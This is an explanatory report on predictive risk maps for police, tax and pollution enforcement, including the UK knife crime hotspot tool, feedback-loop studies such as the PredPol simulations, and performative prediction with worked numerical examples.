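# Predictive risk maps as enforcement targeting tools: feedback loops, validation and oversight

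## What happens when a risk map decides where inspectors go?

A predictive risk map shows where rule-breaking is likely. A statistical model uses records of past violations to give each place a risk score, an estimate of how likely a violation is there, and the map colours places by score. Police forces use such maps to plan patrols. Tax authorities and environmental regulators do something similar without a map: they score tax returns or factories, then audit or inspect those with the highest scores. These are all forms of enforcement targeting, which agencies want because they can check only a small part of what they oversee. But whatever officers find goes into the records used to calculate the next scores. This feedback loop is sometimes harmless, but sometimes it keeps sending officers to places mainly because officers have been there before.

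A large example is now running in England and Wales. The UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, published on 9 April 2026, announced more than £26 million for extra operations in 27 police force areas that together account for 90% of knife crime in the two countries. The Home Office, the interior ministry, has given those forces a tool that picks out hotspots to within 0.1 square kilometres. The hotspots will get more patrols, new cameras, live facial recognition and walk-through knife detectors. *Protecting Lives, Building Hope*, the government's plan to halve knife crime within a decade, published the same week, reports that the tool divides the country into 1.46 million hexagons and that all the knife crime police recorded from April 2024 to March 2025 fell in under 2.5% of them.

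That last figure is less stark than it sounds. *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), the Office for National Statistics' July bulletin, reports 53,096 knife offences in that year. Even if each had occurred in a different hexagon, they could have covered at most 3.6% of all hexagons. The colour key for central London, which runs up to 45 or more offences in a single hexagon, is better evidence of concentration. The government also cautions that nobody has checked the location data with individual police forces.

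The UK government is developing a more ambitious map, though slowly. In August 2025 its *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* promised an interactive AI map that would predict where knife crime was likely and spot early signs of anti-social behaviour. It would draw on data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". The first £4 million was to produce prototypes by April 2026, with full operation by 2030. According to *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* from UKRI, the public research funder that runs the project, part of the early work was getting agencies to share data. When the April deadline came, Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) announced a second phase that "will develop" the map. As of 27 July, UKRI's *Safer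 Streets mission* still listed the map as something to develop by 2030. The outputs on that page include no map prototype, only a dashboard for safety in parks, a police training simulation and a study of chatbots in violence against women. For now, police forces have the simpler tool, the hexagons.

### One turn of the loop

The feedback loop starts with police records of where and when offences happened, made after a victim reports a crime or an officer makes an arrest. Much crime is never recorded. The ONS estimates that victims reported only 36% of the crimes its national survey picked up (excluding fraud and computer misuse), and it regards police records as better indicators of police activity than of crime trends.

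The simplest model counts past offences in each cell and makes its forecast by assuming that next year will look like last year. The hexagon map seems to be of this kind. The government presents it as identifying where knife crime is "most likely to happen", but the figures it has published are counts of past offences.

Even a simple count of past crimes depends on choices. In *What are we measuring?*, produced at the University of Leeds under the crime map project, Davies, Birks and Smith identify three: the size of the cells, how many months of history to count, and how often to redraw the list. They tested different settings on three years of data on violence and sexual offences in West Yorkshire. Smaller cells and shorter histories concentrated more of the crime in fewer places, which appears useful when patrols are limited, but the hotspots also moved more from one period to the next.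 Patrols can follow hotspots that move every month, but fixed measures such as a redesigned junction or a new youth club can't.

The scores then become a ranked list with a cut-off. Safer Streets' *Scaling up* (2025), a post from the same project, describes one method, which counts crimes in each hexagon over the last one, three and twelve months, marks the top 0.1% in each count, then ranks the hexagons by how often they were marked over three years. On a map of 1.46 million hexagons, 0.1% is about 1,460 places. The next hexagon on the list is left out even though its score is almost the same.

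Once the map has been drawn, officers go out on patrol. *Update on Knife Crime Concentration Fund (KCCF)* (Harper, 2026), a detective superintendent's report to Cambridgeshire's police accountability board, shows that two officers paid from the fund logged 306 patrol hours in one area of Peterborough city centre in April and May 2026. They made 11 arrests, carried out 8 stop searches and had more than 300 conversations or other contacts with the public. The report does not break the arrests down by offence, so readers cannot tell how many began with a call from a victim and how many resulted from the officers' presence. Meanwhile, the force has been building a new reporting process to identify offences inside the area's boundary, and it sends monthly and quarterly returns to the Home Office. The next map can use the updated records.

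How much patrols distort the next map depends on the offence. A knifepoint robbery is usually a reported incident, recorded because the victim told the police, whether or not an officer was nearby. Knife possession is usually a discovered incident, recorded because an officer searched someone, so more searching produces more recorded offences. The UK government leaves possession out of its headline measure for this reason, although police recorded 28,596 such offences in the year to September 2025. If the hexagon map follows the same definition, its feedback loop is fairly weak. The AI map's loop could be stronger, since criminal records and data on known offenders depend heavily on whom the police already know.

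### From informing to allocating

A police commander can ignore a risk map more easily than the conditions of a grant. *Knife Crime Concentrations Fund (KCCF) 2026/27* (2026), a decision record from Humberside's elected police and crime commissioner, describes one such grant. The Home Office picked the 27 forces with the most knife crime over three years and weighted their shares by volume. Humberside's share is £459,010. Each force then selects its worst small areas, writes a plan for each, and carries it out. Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots* (2026) reported that forces must agree those areas with the Home Office to get the money, and that their plans should aim to cut knife crime by at least 33% over two years.

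In Peterborough, a Home Office funding criterion changed the boundary of the mapped area. Harper writes that the original hexagon was too small to meet the 10% criterion, so the force adopted a larger area with 11% of its knife offences, excluding domestic abuse. Two officers now patrol it.

The design limits the feedback loop by capping patrols at 40% of a grant and directing much of the rest to working out why a place has a problem. In Brixton, in south London, the map flagged two hexagons, and the police and the council traced the trouble mainly to phone robberies. Their response included youth outreach and changes to sites where people hid weapons. This work uncovers fewer incidents than searches do, so it adds less to the records.

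The funding formula also creates a feedback loop. If the Home Office keeps weighting shares by recorded volume, a force that cuts its knife crime will be due less money next time, and a force that records more will be due more. Any formula will leave some forces worse off. Davies and colleagues compared several ways of allocating hexagons: choosing the worst ones nationally, giving every force the same number, or allocating them by the size of the workforce or of the crime problem. They list the last as the Home Office's current method. Allocating hexagons according to crime gave the largest national reductions but the most uneven workloads. Even so, the reductions were modest. Assuming a 35% cut in each of 420 hexagons, they estimated that national knife crime would fall by about 2.5%. A rough calculation for the fund gives a similar figure. Cutting a tenth of the offences by a third, in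 forces with 90% of the national total, would reduce that total by about 3%.

### A hundred sites and ten inspections

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 sites but can inspect only ten. It ranks the sites by risk score, inspects the top ten and finds violations at eight. Its hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violation, is 80%.

The 80% hit rate doesn't show whether the model is good, because that depends on the other 90 sites, which nobody inspected. The table gives three possibilities, all with the same hit rate.

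| Violations at the 90 unvisited sites | Violations at all 100 sites | Share of violations the inspectors found | Expected hit rate of ten random visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 80% | 10% |
| 32 | 40 | 20% | 40% |
| 72 | 80 | 10% | 80% |

The model is excellent in the top row, but in the bottom row the regulator would have done just as well choosing sites at random. The hit rate covers only the ten sites the model chose, so it gives no information about the others.

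Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the true outcome is known only for the cases someone chose to inspect. After the first year, the regulator has results for ten sites and none for the other 90. The ten aren't a representative sample, because they were selected for their high predicted risk. If the developers of next year's model record the missing results as "no violation", they will count 90 uninspected sites as compliant. Complaints from neighbours would fill in a few of the missing results, but mostly for sites with people nearby.

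The regulator could instead use two of its ten visits each year to inspect sites drawn at random from the other 90, a practice known as exploration. It would learn almost nothing from two visits, but after five years it would have made ten. If conditions held steady, it could expect to find roughly zero, four or eight violations in those ten visits, depending on which row of the table was true. In exchange, it would make two fewer visits a year to sites with an 80% chance of a violation.

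### Three effects in one number

If the regulator returns to the same ten sites in the second year and finds violations at only four, the hit rate has halved. Three different things could cause a change like this, and people often confuse them.

Changes in detection can alter the inspection record even when sites behave as before. For example, inspectors who spend half as long at each site may miss more problems. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on models that affect their own data, gives the example of a bank whose later data covers only the loans it approved.

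Deterrence is a real fall in violations. Four of the operators may have started to comply after a bad first visit or for fear of another. Enforcement is meant to have this effect, but deterrence makes the forecast look less accurate. If patrols stop the robberies at a junction, next year's count falls, and an analyst comparing the map with the outcome will count the hexagon as a miss. Fybish and Susnjak call such a loop self-negating. The opposite is a self-fulfilling loop, as when a bank charges a supposedly risky borrower so much interest that he defaults. Research on performative prediction covers forecasts that change their own outcomes in these ways.

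The people under scrutiny can also learn what draws attention and adjust to it. Four operators might have worked out that inspectors come in spring and moved their dumping to the autumn. The file would then look the same as if violations had fallen, even though they had not. Something similar could happen with knife crime. Patrols and knife arches are visible, and the government has published hexagon maps of Soho and central Birmingham, so a robber can move a few streets away. If crime were counted only inside the hotspot, this would look like a success.

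Telling these apart requires a measurement that does not depend on where the inspectors were. Hospital admissions provide one for serious knife crime. In the year to March 2026 recorded knife offences fell by 8%, the ONS reports, and hospital admissions for assault with a sharp object fell by 5%. Hospitals admit the wounded wherever the police are, so the fall in offences is probably not just a change in recording. It is not evidence that the new fund works, because the fund's patrols in Peterborough began only on 1 April 2026.

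### Policing, tax and pollution control

Policing, tax and pollution control all have the feedback loop, and all have more cases than inspectors. They differ first in who supplies the records. Police records come from victims, witnesses and officers, and hardly ever from the offender. Taxpayers file their own returns, though in many countries employers and banks also send figures that the authority can compare before any audit. Factories often measure and report their own discharges. So in tax and pollution control, the party with something to hide may supply the data behind its own risk score, which makes it much easier to adapt to the targeting.

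Pollution is probably the easiest to measure independently of inspections, since a sensor in the river detects some pollutants whether or not an inspector has visited. Tax authorities have no such sensor for undeclared cash. The closest they have is a thorough audit of a random sample, and auditors miss things too. Policing is somewhere in between. The national crime survey does not rely on police records, but it cannot cover offences without a specific victim, such as drug possession, and records of those offences depend most on where officers look.

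The burden on the person inspected varies even more. An audit means paperwork, worry and perhaps an accountant's bill, and a site inspection takes up staff time. In a stop and search, police search a person in the street. The UK government cites a national survey in which half of 101 children who had been searched said they trusted the police less afterwards, had felt humiliated and had found it traumatic. Black people in England and Wales are 3.8 times as likely to be searched as white people. A wrong forecast can lead police to search someone who lives in a hotspot and is carrying nothing illegal.

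Police also have fewer ways to fill gaps in their data than some other enforcement bodies. A tax authority can audit a few returns at random, and an environmental regulator can inspect a few factories unannounced. Ordinary stop and search powers require an officer to suspect the individual, so a police force cannot fill these gaps by searching passers-by at random. It can vary where it patrols and use sources that don't require an officer to be present, such as victims' reports and hospital admissions.

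## When does the loop run away?

Police discover and record more incidents where they patrol more. If a model gives those records enough weight, a small difference between two areas can grow until one gets nearly all the patrols, far beyond its true share of crime. Researchers understand fairly well when this runaway feedback happens, but mostly from mathematics and simulations. The Markup (2021), an American news site, reported that independent reviews of the software are rare because the companies that make it have not released their raw data.

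### A forecast borrowed from earthquakes

Much of the research deals with PredPol, a program that an American company of the same name sold to police forces. The company is one of the few to have published its method. The program divides a city into small square cells and calculates, for each cell n, the predicted number of crimes per day at time t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the cell's background rate, its steady level of recorded crime. The sum covers every past crime in the cell, where tᵢ is the time of crime i. Each crime immediately raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase fades at a speed that depends on ω. Over all later days, the increase adds up to θ extra predicted crimes. If θ were 0.3 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would initially raise the forecast by 0.03 crimes a day, half of that increase would be gone after a week, and the total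 would come to 0.3 of a crime.

Seismologists use models of this type for aftershocks. In criminology, the idea is that burglars return to areas where they have succeeded and that gang violence provokes retaliation. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, note that earlier versions also spread the increase to nearby places, while the version in PredPol's field trials kept it inside the cell.

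PredPol's founders called the program race-neutral because its only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes. But the formula treats a burglary reported by a victim the same as an offence found by a patrol. When officers patrol a cell and record an offence there, the cell's score rises, and they are more likely to be sent back the next day. Unreported crime in a cell without a patrol does not raise that cell's score.

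### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. They needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, and a national health survey asks people about drug use. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square.

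Estimated drug use was spread across the city roughly in line with population, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. The algorithm reproduced the pattern in the records it started with, without any feedback at this stage.

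A second simulation of the same year added the loop by increasing recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and including the extra records in the next day's forecast. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares, relative to the rest, rose increasingly above its level in the first run. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation can't show how large the effect would be in a real city. The direction of the effect is more certain, because any extra record raises a square's score in PredPol's formula.

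PredPol objected that it did not use drug offences or arrests in its forecasts. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because it allowed a comparison with a survey. She added that the Oakland file contained crime reports as well as arrests, and that the loop would distort even records that began as a fair sample. Isaac (2018) adds in his doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop*, that a PredPol lobbyist selling to the San Francisco police had listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict.

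A stronger objection is that the survey estimates show where drug users live, while the police records show where officers found drugs. Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the records concerned possession rather than dealing. The remaining third could well have clustered in street markets, so some of the 200-fold gap may be real.

### Two areas and one officer

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reduced the problem to a model they could solve exactly. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and goes to the matching area. If he discovers an incident there, he adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of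 A's share of crime and the chance that he goes to A.

Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. The correct share is 50%, but the urn doesn't tend to move towards it. The officer finds crime in proportion to his visits, so the new records match the split he already follows. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely. With 80 red and 20 black, the long-run share will probably be within about eight points of 80%. An old bias in the records persists indefinitely, but it doesn't grow.

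Now suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up an incident and a visit to B an 11% chance. A's true share of crime is 10/21, or 47.6%. If the urn starts half red, the officer splits his days evenly and 47.6% of the incidents he finds are in A, which is correct. But those incidents lower the share of red balls, so he goes to A a little less. Once he goes there on 47.6% of days, only 45.2% of the new incidents he finds are in A. At every split, A's share of the incidents found is lower than its share of visits, so the red share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the limit all patrols go to B, even though its crime rate is only one percentage point higher.

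But the urn can take a very long time to approach its limit. In this simple version, the ratio of red to black balls halves only after the number of black balls has grown about 2,000-fold. Starting from 50 of each, that would take one officer thousands of years. It would happen faster in practice, because real forces record more incidents and real systems drop old data, which gives each new find more weight.

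Ensign and colleagues built both features into a simulation with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the two regions with the most incidents, started the urn with 609 and 379 balls, and had officers find an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. A fair split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first region, but over 1,000 simulated days that share converged to 100%.

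### Adding victims' reports

Reported incidents work against this, because they arrive from both areas whether or not the officer is there. Ensign and colleagues give each kind of record a weight and derive the share of patrols that A gets in the long run. Let a and b be the crime rates in A and B, with B's the higher, and let w be the weight on discovered incidents, so that reported incidents have the weight 1 − w. If officers and residents both record crime at its true rate, A's true share is s = a/(a + b), and its long-run share of patrols is

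x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − κs )

where κ = (1 − w)(a + b) / (w(b − a)).

κ measures the reported incidents from both areas relative to the gap between their discovered incidents. When κ is large, x is close to the true share. When κ is close to zero, A gets almost no patrols.

For crime rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, κ = (0.5 × 0.21) / (0.5 × 0.01) = 21. A's share is then x = 11 − √(121 − 10), or 46.4%, close to the true 47.6%. With 95% of the weight on discovered incidents, κ drops to about 1.1 and A's share to 29%. The table also includes other weights and a second pair of areas whose crime rates differ more.

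| Weight on discovered incidents | A's patrol share, rates 10% and 11% | A's patrol share, rates 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the true share) | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 80% | 43.0% | 15.7% |
| 90% | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 95% | 29.0% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The severity of the loop depends mainly on the data mix. In the first pair of areas, the error at equal weights is too small for a commander to notice. At 95%, area A loses about two-fifths of the patrols it should have. A forecast of knifepoint robberies belongs near the top of the table, and a forecast of drug possession near the bottom.

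The second pair shows that the loop does more damage where crime rates differ. Even at equal weights, A gets 26.8% of patrols instead of 33.3%. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is awkward, because a forecast is only useful when places differ. If the rates are equal, any weight on reported incidents brings the split to 50%.

### Discounting the expected finds

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. When the officer discovers an incident, he draws a second ball, and he adds a ball for the incident only if the second ball is the other colour. The more often he goes to an area, the larger the share of his discoveries there that he discards.

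Suppose the urn is 90% red, and areas A and B again have crime rates of 10% and 11%. In 1,000 days the officer visits A 900 times and finds 90 incidents, and visits B 100 times and finds 11, so A seems to have 89% of the crime. The correction keeps each incident found in A with a probability of 10%, which leaves 9, and each incident found in B with a probability of 90%, which leaves 9.9. The ratio of 9 to 9.9 equals the true ratio of 10 to 11.

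This correction works for any split. If the officer goes to A with probability x, new red balls arrive at the rate x × a × (1 − x) and new black ones at the rate (1 − x) × b × x. Both rates contain the factor x(1 − x), so their ratio is a to b. Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they give more weight to people their sampling method was less likely to reach. Weighting keeps all the records, whereas the correction in the example discards about 80 of 101 finds.

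Reported incidents need no such discount because they don't depend on where the officer went. They are the only information from the area he did not visit, so Ensign and colleagues give them full weight there. The urn then gains balls for each area at that area's true rate.

The correction also works with a closed commercial product, because it can filter the input data without changing the program. Ensign and colleagues tested this on PredPol's algorithm with the Oakland data, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days and repeating a simulated year 300 times. Without the filter, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct level. Adding many reported incidents did not fix this. With the filter, the shares were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct level.

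### What real systems do differently

The correction recovers the ratio of finds per visit, which equals the ratio of crime only if officers are equally likely to find a given crime in both places. If they search twice as many people per visit in A, the corrected records will still show A with twice the crime it has. Ensign and colleagues concede that if crime is not recorded accurately, the feedback problems remain and their solution may fail.

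Victims' reports may also depend on police presence. Isaac cites a 1998 study by the economist Steven Levitt of 26 large American cities, in which 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.5% higher reporting rate for household thefts. The effect is small, but reported incidents are therefore not a fully independent check.

The way police use the scores is probably a bigger problem. The officer in the urn model visits both areas in proportion to their scores, but most forces send patrols to a short list of the highest-scoring cells, such as the worst knife crime hexagons. A cell that no patrol visits has no finds to weight up, so the correction cannot work there. Only patrols sent to explore such cells could supply the missing records.

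The urn model also treats the crime rate as fixed, so patrols never prevent crime. It has two areas and one type of crime, and uses only incident counts. Ensign and colleagues expect the result to hold for more areas, but they did not study how several types of crime would interact when officers discover some easily and others hardly at all.

### If the police used only victims' reports

In reply to this concern, PredPol said that it left out arrests, drug offences and traffic citations, and Azavea, the original maker of a rival program called HunchLab, said that its crime data came from victims rather than arrests. In the urn model, a weight of zero on discovered incidents gives the correct split, but only if victims in every area are equally likely to call the police.

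Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when crime reporting rates differ between districts. They used a 2014 survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime that year and whether they had told the police. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%. They simulated six years of crime to match these rates, removed the unreported crimes, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city.

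Given all the simulated crimes, the model predicted about the right number of hotspots in each district. With only the reported crimes, it was badly wrong in some districts. Usaquén has the city's highest rate of victims and its lowest reporting rate, and the model predicted only 20.4% of the true number of hotspots there. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims report, it predicted 126.1% of the true number. A cell in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed on average 2.7 times as much real crime as a cell in Kennedy to be predicted as a hotspot. A much simpler model, a weighted average of each cell's past counts, made similar errors, so the fault was in the data.

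No patrols moved in this simulation, so there was no loop. Excluding discovered incidents stops the runaway, but it leaves a fixed error that can be just as large. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the true rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, victims report 13% of crimes in A and 33% in B, the lowest and highest reporting rates in Bogotá. On victims' reports alone, A would get 26% of the patrols, which is worse than the 29% it got with accurate reporting and 95% of the weight on discovered incidents.

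A force might try to correct for this by dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate. When Akpinar and colleagues did so, the number of hotspots per district came closer to the truth, but the method often picked the wrong cells within the district, because reporting differs from street to street and the survey has only district averages. Victim surveys also usually record where people live rather than where the crime happened. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a check that needs no survey. It compares an area's records with those of similar areas and flags the ones that look out of line, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing.

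This error doesn't always harm the poor, and in Bogotá it didn't follow wealth in any simple way. Usaquén is one of the city's richest districts, and the districts that got too many hotspots were middle-class, lower-middle-class and working-class. The researchers warn that other cities may differ.

### How the model adds its own error

The choice of model matters as well as the data. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes a simulation of two districts with the same amount of crime that start with 20% and 80% of patrols. When police allocated patrols in proportion to past records, the split stayed at 20 to 80, much as the urn model predicts. When they used naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, all the patrols were in the second district after about 40 weeks.

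The naive Bayes model ran away even when crime and initial patrols were equal across districts. In ten runs, it sent all patrols to the first district five times and to the second five times. Some runs took 75 weeks and one took more than 400. According to FRA, such models react to random variation in the data and amplify it. Logistic regression, another standard method, behaved the same way.

Reporting helped when residents of both districts reported crime at the same rate. When one district reported more than twice as much as the other and true crime was nearly equal, most patrols went to the district with slightly less crime. When nobody reported anything, patrols could end up where crime was easiest to see instead of most common; for example, police come across drug dealing in the street far more easily than business fraud.

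FRA also simulated 25 neighbourhoods with an earthquake-type model and patrols concentrated on hotspots. Crime was equally common everywhere, but five neighbourhoods started with higher historical crime figures. After a simulated year, predicted rates had risen in those five and fallen in the rest. Even when the historical records were accurate, the model exaggerated the real differences between neighbourhoods.

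These runs assumed that a police visit makes officers five times as likely to detect a crime, a number FRA chose to keep the results easy to interpret. The runs were also fully automatic. FRA notes that in practice people would question the forecasts before acting on them, and a commander would presumably notice long before one of the two districts had no patrols.

### Baltimore

The most detailed simulation so far uses real crime records from Baltimore, a largely segregated American city whose police began using predictive tools around 2018. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol's model with two ordinary hotspot maps, which show where recorded crime is densest. One map uses the past month of records, and the other uses a year or more. The comparison is useful because a force that gives up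 predictive software will probably go back to hotspot maps.

The simulation ran for 300 days from 1 January 2019 in eight settings. The settings differed in the number of officers (40 or 400), the offences covered (all crimes or only aggravated assaults) and whether the records included victims' reports. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there. In the settings with reports, victims reported 40% of crimes.

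On average, PredPol did better than the maps. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in six it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But its patrols became more unevenly spread in all eight settings, while the one-month map's did in six and the one-year map's in three. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six settings. PredPol's advantage might not last much beyond the 300 days, and a city that tested it for a few months could easily miss this.

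PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time when the simulations included only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when they included all crimes. With all crimes, the neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed were mainly White, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. The loop was less steady than in the two-area model. When reported crime moved to a different part of the city, patrols followed it, and the racial gap sometimes narrowed for a while.

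Semsar and colleagues see this as evidence against the common assumption, drawn from Oakland, that predictive policing is biased only against Black neighbourhoods. But Lum and Isaac measured bias by comparing patrols with a health survey, while the Baltimore study compared them with crimes in the police's own database, which it treated as all the crimes that happened. If Baltimore's officers had recorded more of the crime in Black neighbourhoods than in White ones, extra patrols in Black neighbourhoods would look justified in the simulation. The simulation also used the same 40% reporting rate everywhere, so it could not produce the distortion that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá.

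## What if the forecast changes what it forecasts?

The urn model leaves out deterrence. When inspections prevent violations, the forecast that directed them changes the outcome it predicted, and the next model is trained on data affected by that change.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for forecasts that change what they forecast. Economists had worried about such forecasts for most of a century, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out in *Performative Prediction* (2023) that machine learning developed without the idea.

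### Stable and optimal forecasts

Ordinary machine learning assumes that all the data come from one fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that appears once an agency uses that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the size of the model's error on a case z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

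PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

Agencies usually cope with changing data by retraining. They fit a model to the latest records, use it, collect new records and fit again. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other θ has a lower average loss on D(θ*), the data that θ* produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it would itself produce. A stable model need not be optimal, because retraining compares models only on the latest data, even though a different model would have led to different data.

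Retraining settles if the data react weakly enough to the model. The condition that Perdomo and colleagues proved has three ingredients. The first, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. M measures how strongly a shift in the data can tilt the loss, and m measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

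L = ε × M / m < 1

For squared error, M and m are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, which means that raising a forecast by one percentage point must change the violation rate by less than one point.

Each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most L times what it was. If L is 0.5, the distance at least halves every round. If L is 0.95, halving it can take 14 rounds, or 14 years for an agency that retrains once a year. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), L also determines whether a forecaster can attach valid margins of error to the predictions once retraining has settled.

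### A worked example

Suppose a regulator oversees many similar sites and gives them all the same forecast f, the share it expects to be in violation. A higher forecast brings more inspections, which deter. The true violation rate is

0.30 − 0.5 × f

Suppose that 30% of sites would violate the rules without inspections, and that each percentage point in the forecast lowers the violation rate by half a point. Suppose also that the regulator learns the true rate every year, so that detection doesn't affect the example.

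In the first year there is no forecast and 30% of sites violate, so the regulator forecasts a rate of 0.30 for the next year. The inspections that follow cut the rate to 0.15. The regulator retrains, forecasts 0.15 and sends fewer inspectors, and the rate rises to 0.225. The next forecast, 0.225, leads to more inspections, and the rate falls to 0.1875. The swings halve each time, and the forecast settles at 0.20, which is called performatively stable because it is the only value at which the forecast and the violation rate agree.

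The most accurate forecast is instead 0.275, if accuracy is measured by average squared error, with each site counted as 1 if it violates and 0 if it does not. For a forecast f and a violation rate p, that error is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Substituting p = 0.30 − 0.5f gives 0.30 − 1.1f + 2f², which is lowest at f = 1.1 / 4 = 0.275.

| Forecast | Sites that violate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
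| 0 (no inspections) | 30% | 0.300 |
| 0.20 (stable) | 20% | 0.160 |
| 0.275 (optimal) | 16.25% | 0.149 |
| 0.30 (the rate without inspections) | 15% | 0.150 |
| 0.60 | 0% | 0.360 |

The regulator's prediction error is lowest when it forecasts 27.5% and only 16.25% of sites violate, so at this optimum it deliberately overstates the risk. The extra inspections make violations rarer and therefore easier to predict, which reduces error by more than the overstatement adds. Retraining would move the forecast away from this optimum, because after a year in which 16.25% of sites violated, the regulator would lower its forecast to match.

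The last row of the table shows why a targeting model should not be judged by accuracy. A forecast of 0.60 would stop every violation, yet it has the largest error of the five. The example also assumes that the regulator can always find more inspectors. With a fixed staff, raising every forecast would achieve nothing, because only the differences between the sites' forecasts would matter.

A regulator could also forecast what would happen without the model, which is 0.30 in this example. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) treats such a baseline forecast as performatively stable under certain conditions, provided each retraining estimates that same no-model outcome. The baseline forecast does not minimise performative risk, but here it comes within 0.00125 of the minimum. It is probably the most useful number for an inspectorate, because it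 measures how much harm there is to prevent.

### When retraining never settles

If deterrence is stronger than one for one, so that the violation rate is 0.30 − 1.2 × f, a stable forecast still exists at about 0.136, but retraining moves the forecast away from it. A regulator that starts at 0.15 next forecasts 0.12, then 0.156, then 0.113, and each swing is 20% larger than the one before. At the thirteenth retraining the forecast reaches zero. The regulator then sends nobody, 30% of sites violate, and the next forecast is 0.30. The resulting crackdown eliminates violations, so the forecast returns to zero. This cycle repeats indefinitely, and each forecast in it is wrong by 30 points. If deterrence were exactly one for one, the swings would stay the same size.

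The strength of the effect is the number of inspections each point of forecast brings, multiplied by the number of violations each inspection prevents, so it depends partly on the agency. A list with a cut-off can make the number of inspections change sharply with the forecast. If a junction just above the cut-off gets daily patrols and one just below gets none, a small change in score could move a junction on and off the list year after year.

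Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses the general case, in which the outcome equals a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the forecast, plus β times the forecast. In the worked example the signal is 0.30 and β is −0.5. Without a correction, retraining converges only if β is between −1 and 1. If the agency adds a penalty δ on large forecasts when it fits the model, retraining converges for β between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With β = −1.2 and δ = 0.5, the cycle disappears and the forecast settles at 0.111. That is too low, since 16.7% of sites would violate at that forecast, but Hardt gives a formula for recovering the stable value. Multiplying 0.111 by 2.7 and dividing by 2.2 gives 0.136.

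Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure β, which equals the second change in the forecast divided by the first. In the worked example, the forecast fell by 0.15, from 0.30 to 0.15, and then rose by 0.075, so β = 0.075 / −0.15 = −0.5. The regulator can then calculate that the signal is 0.30 and set the forecast directly to 0.20, without waiting for the swings to fade.

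This works only if nothing else changes. If the underlying rate had risen from 0.30 to 0.33 before the last measurement, the third forecast would have been 0.255 and the estimated deterrence effect 0.7 instead of 0.5. Hardt acknowledges that the ratio no longer isolates the effect when conditions change. Retraining copes better with drift. As long as the feedback stays weak enough, the influence of the first forecast fades, though the forecasts may never settle if conditions keep changing.

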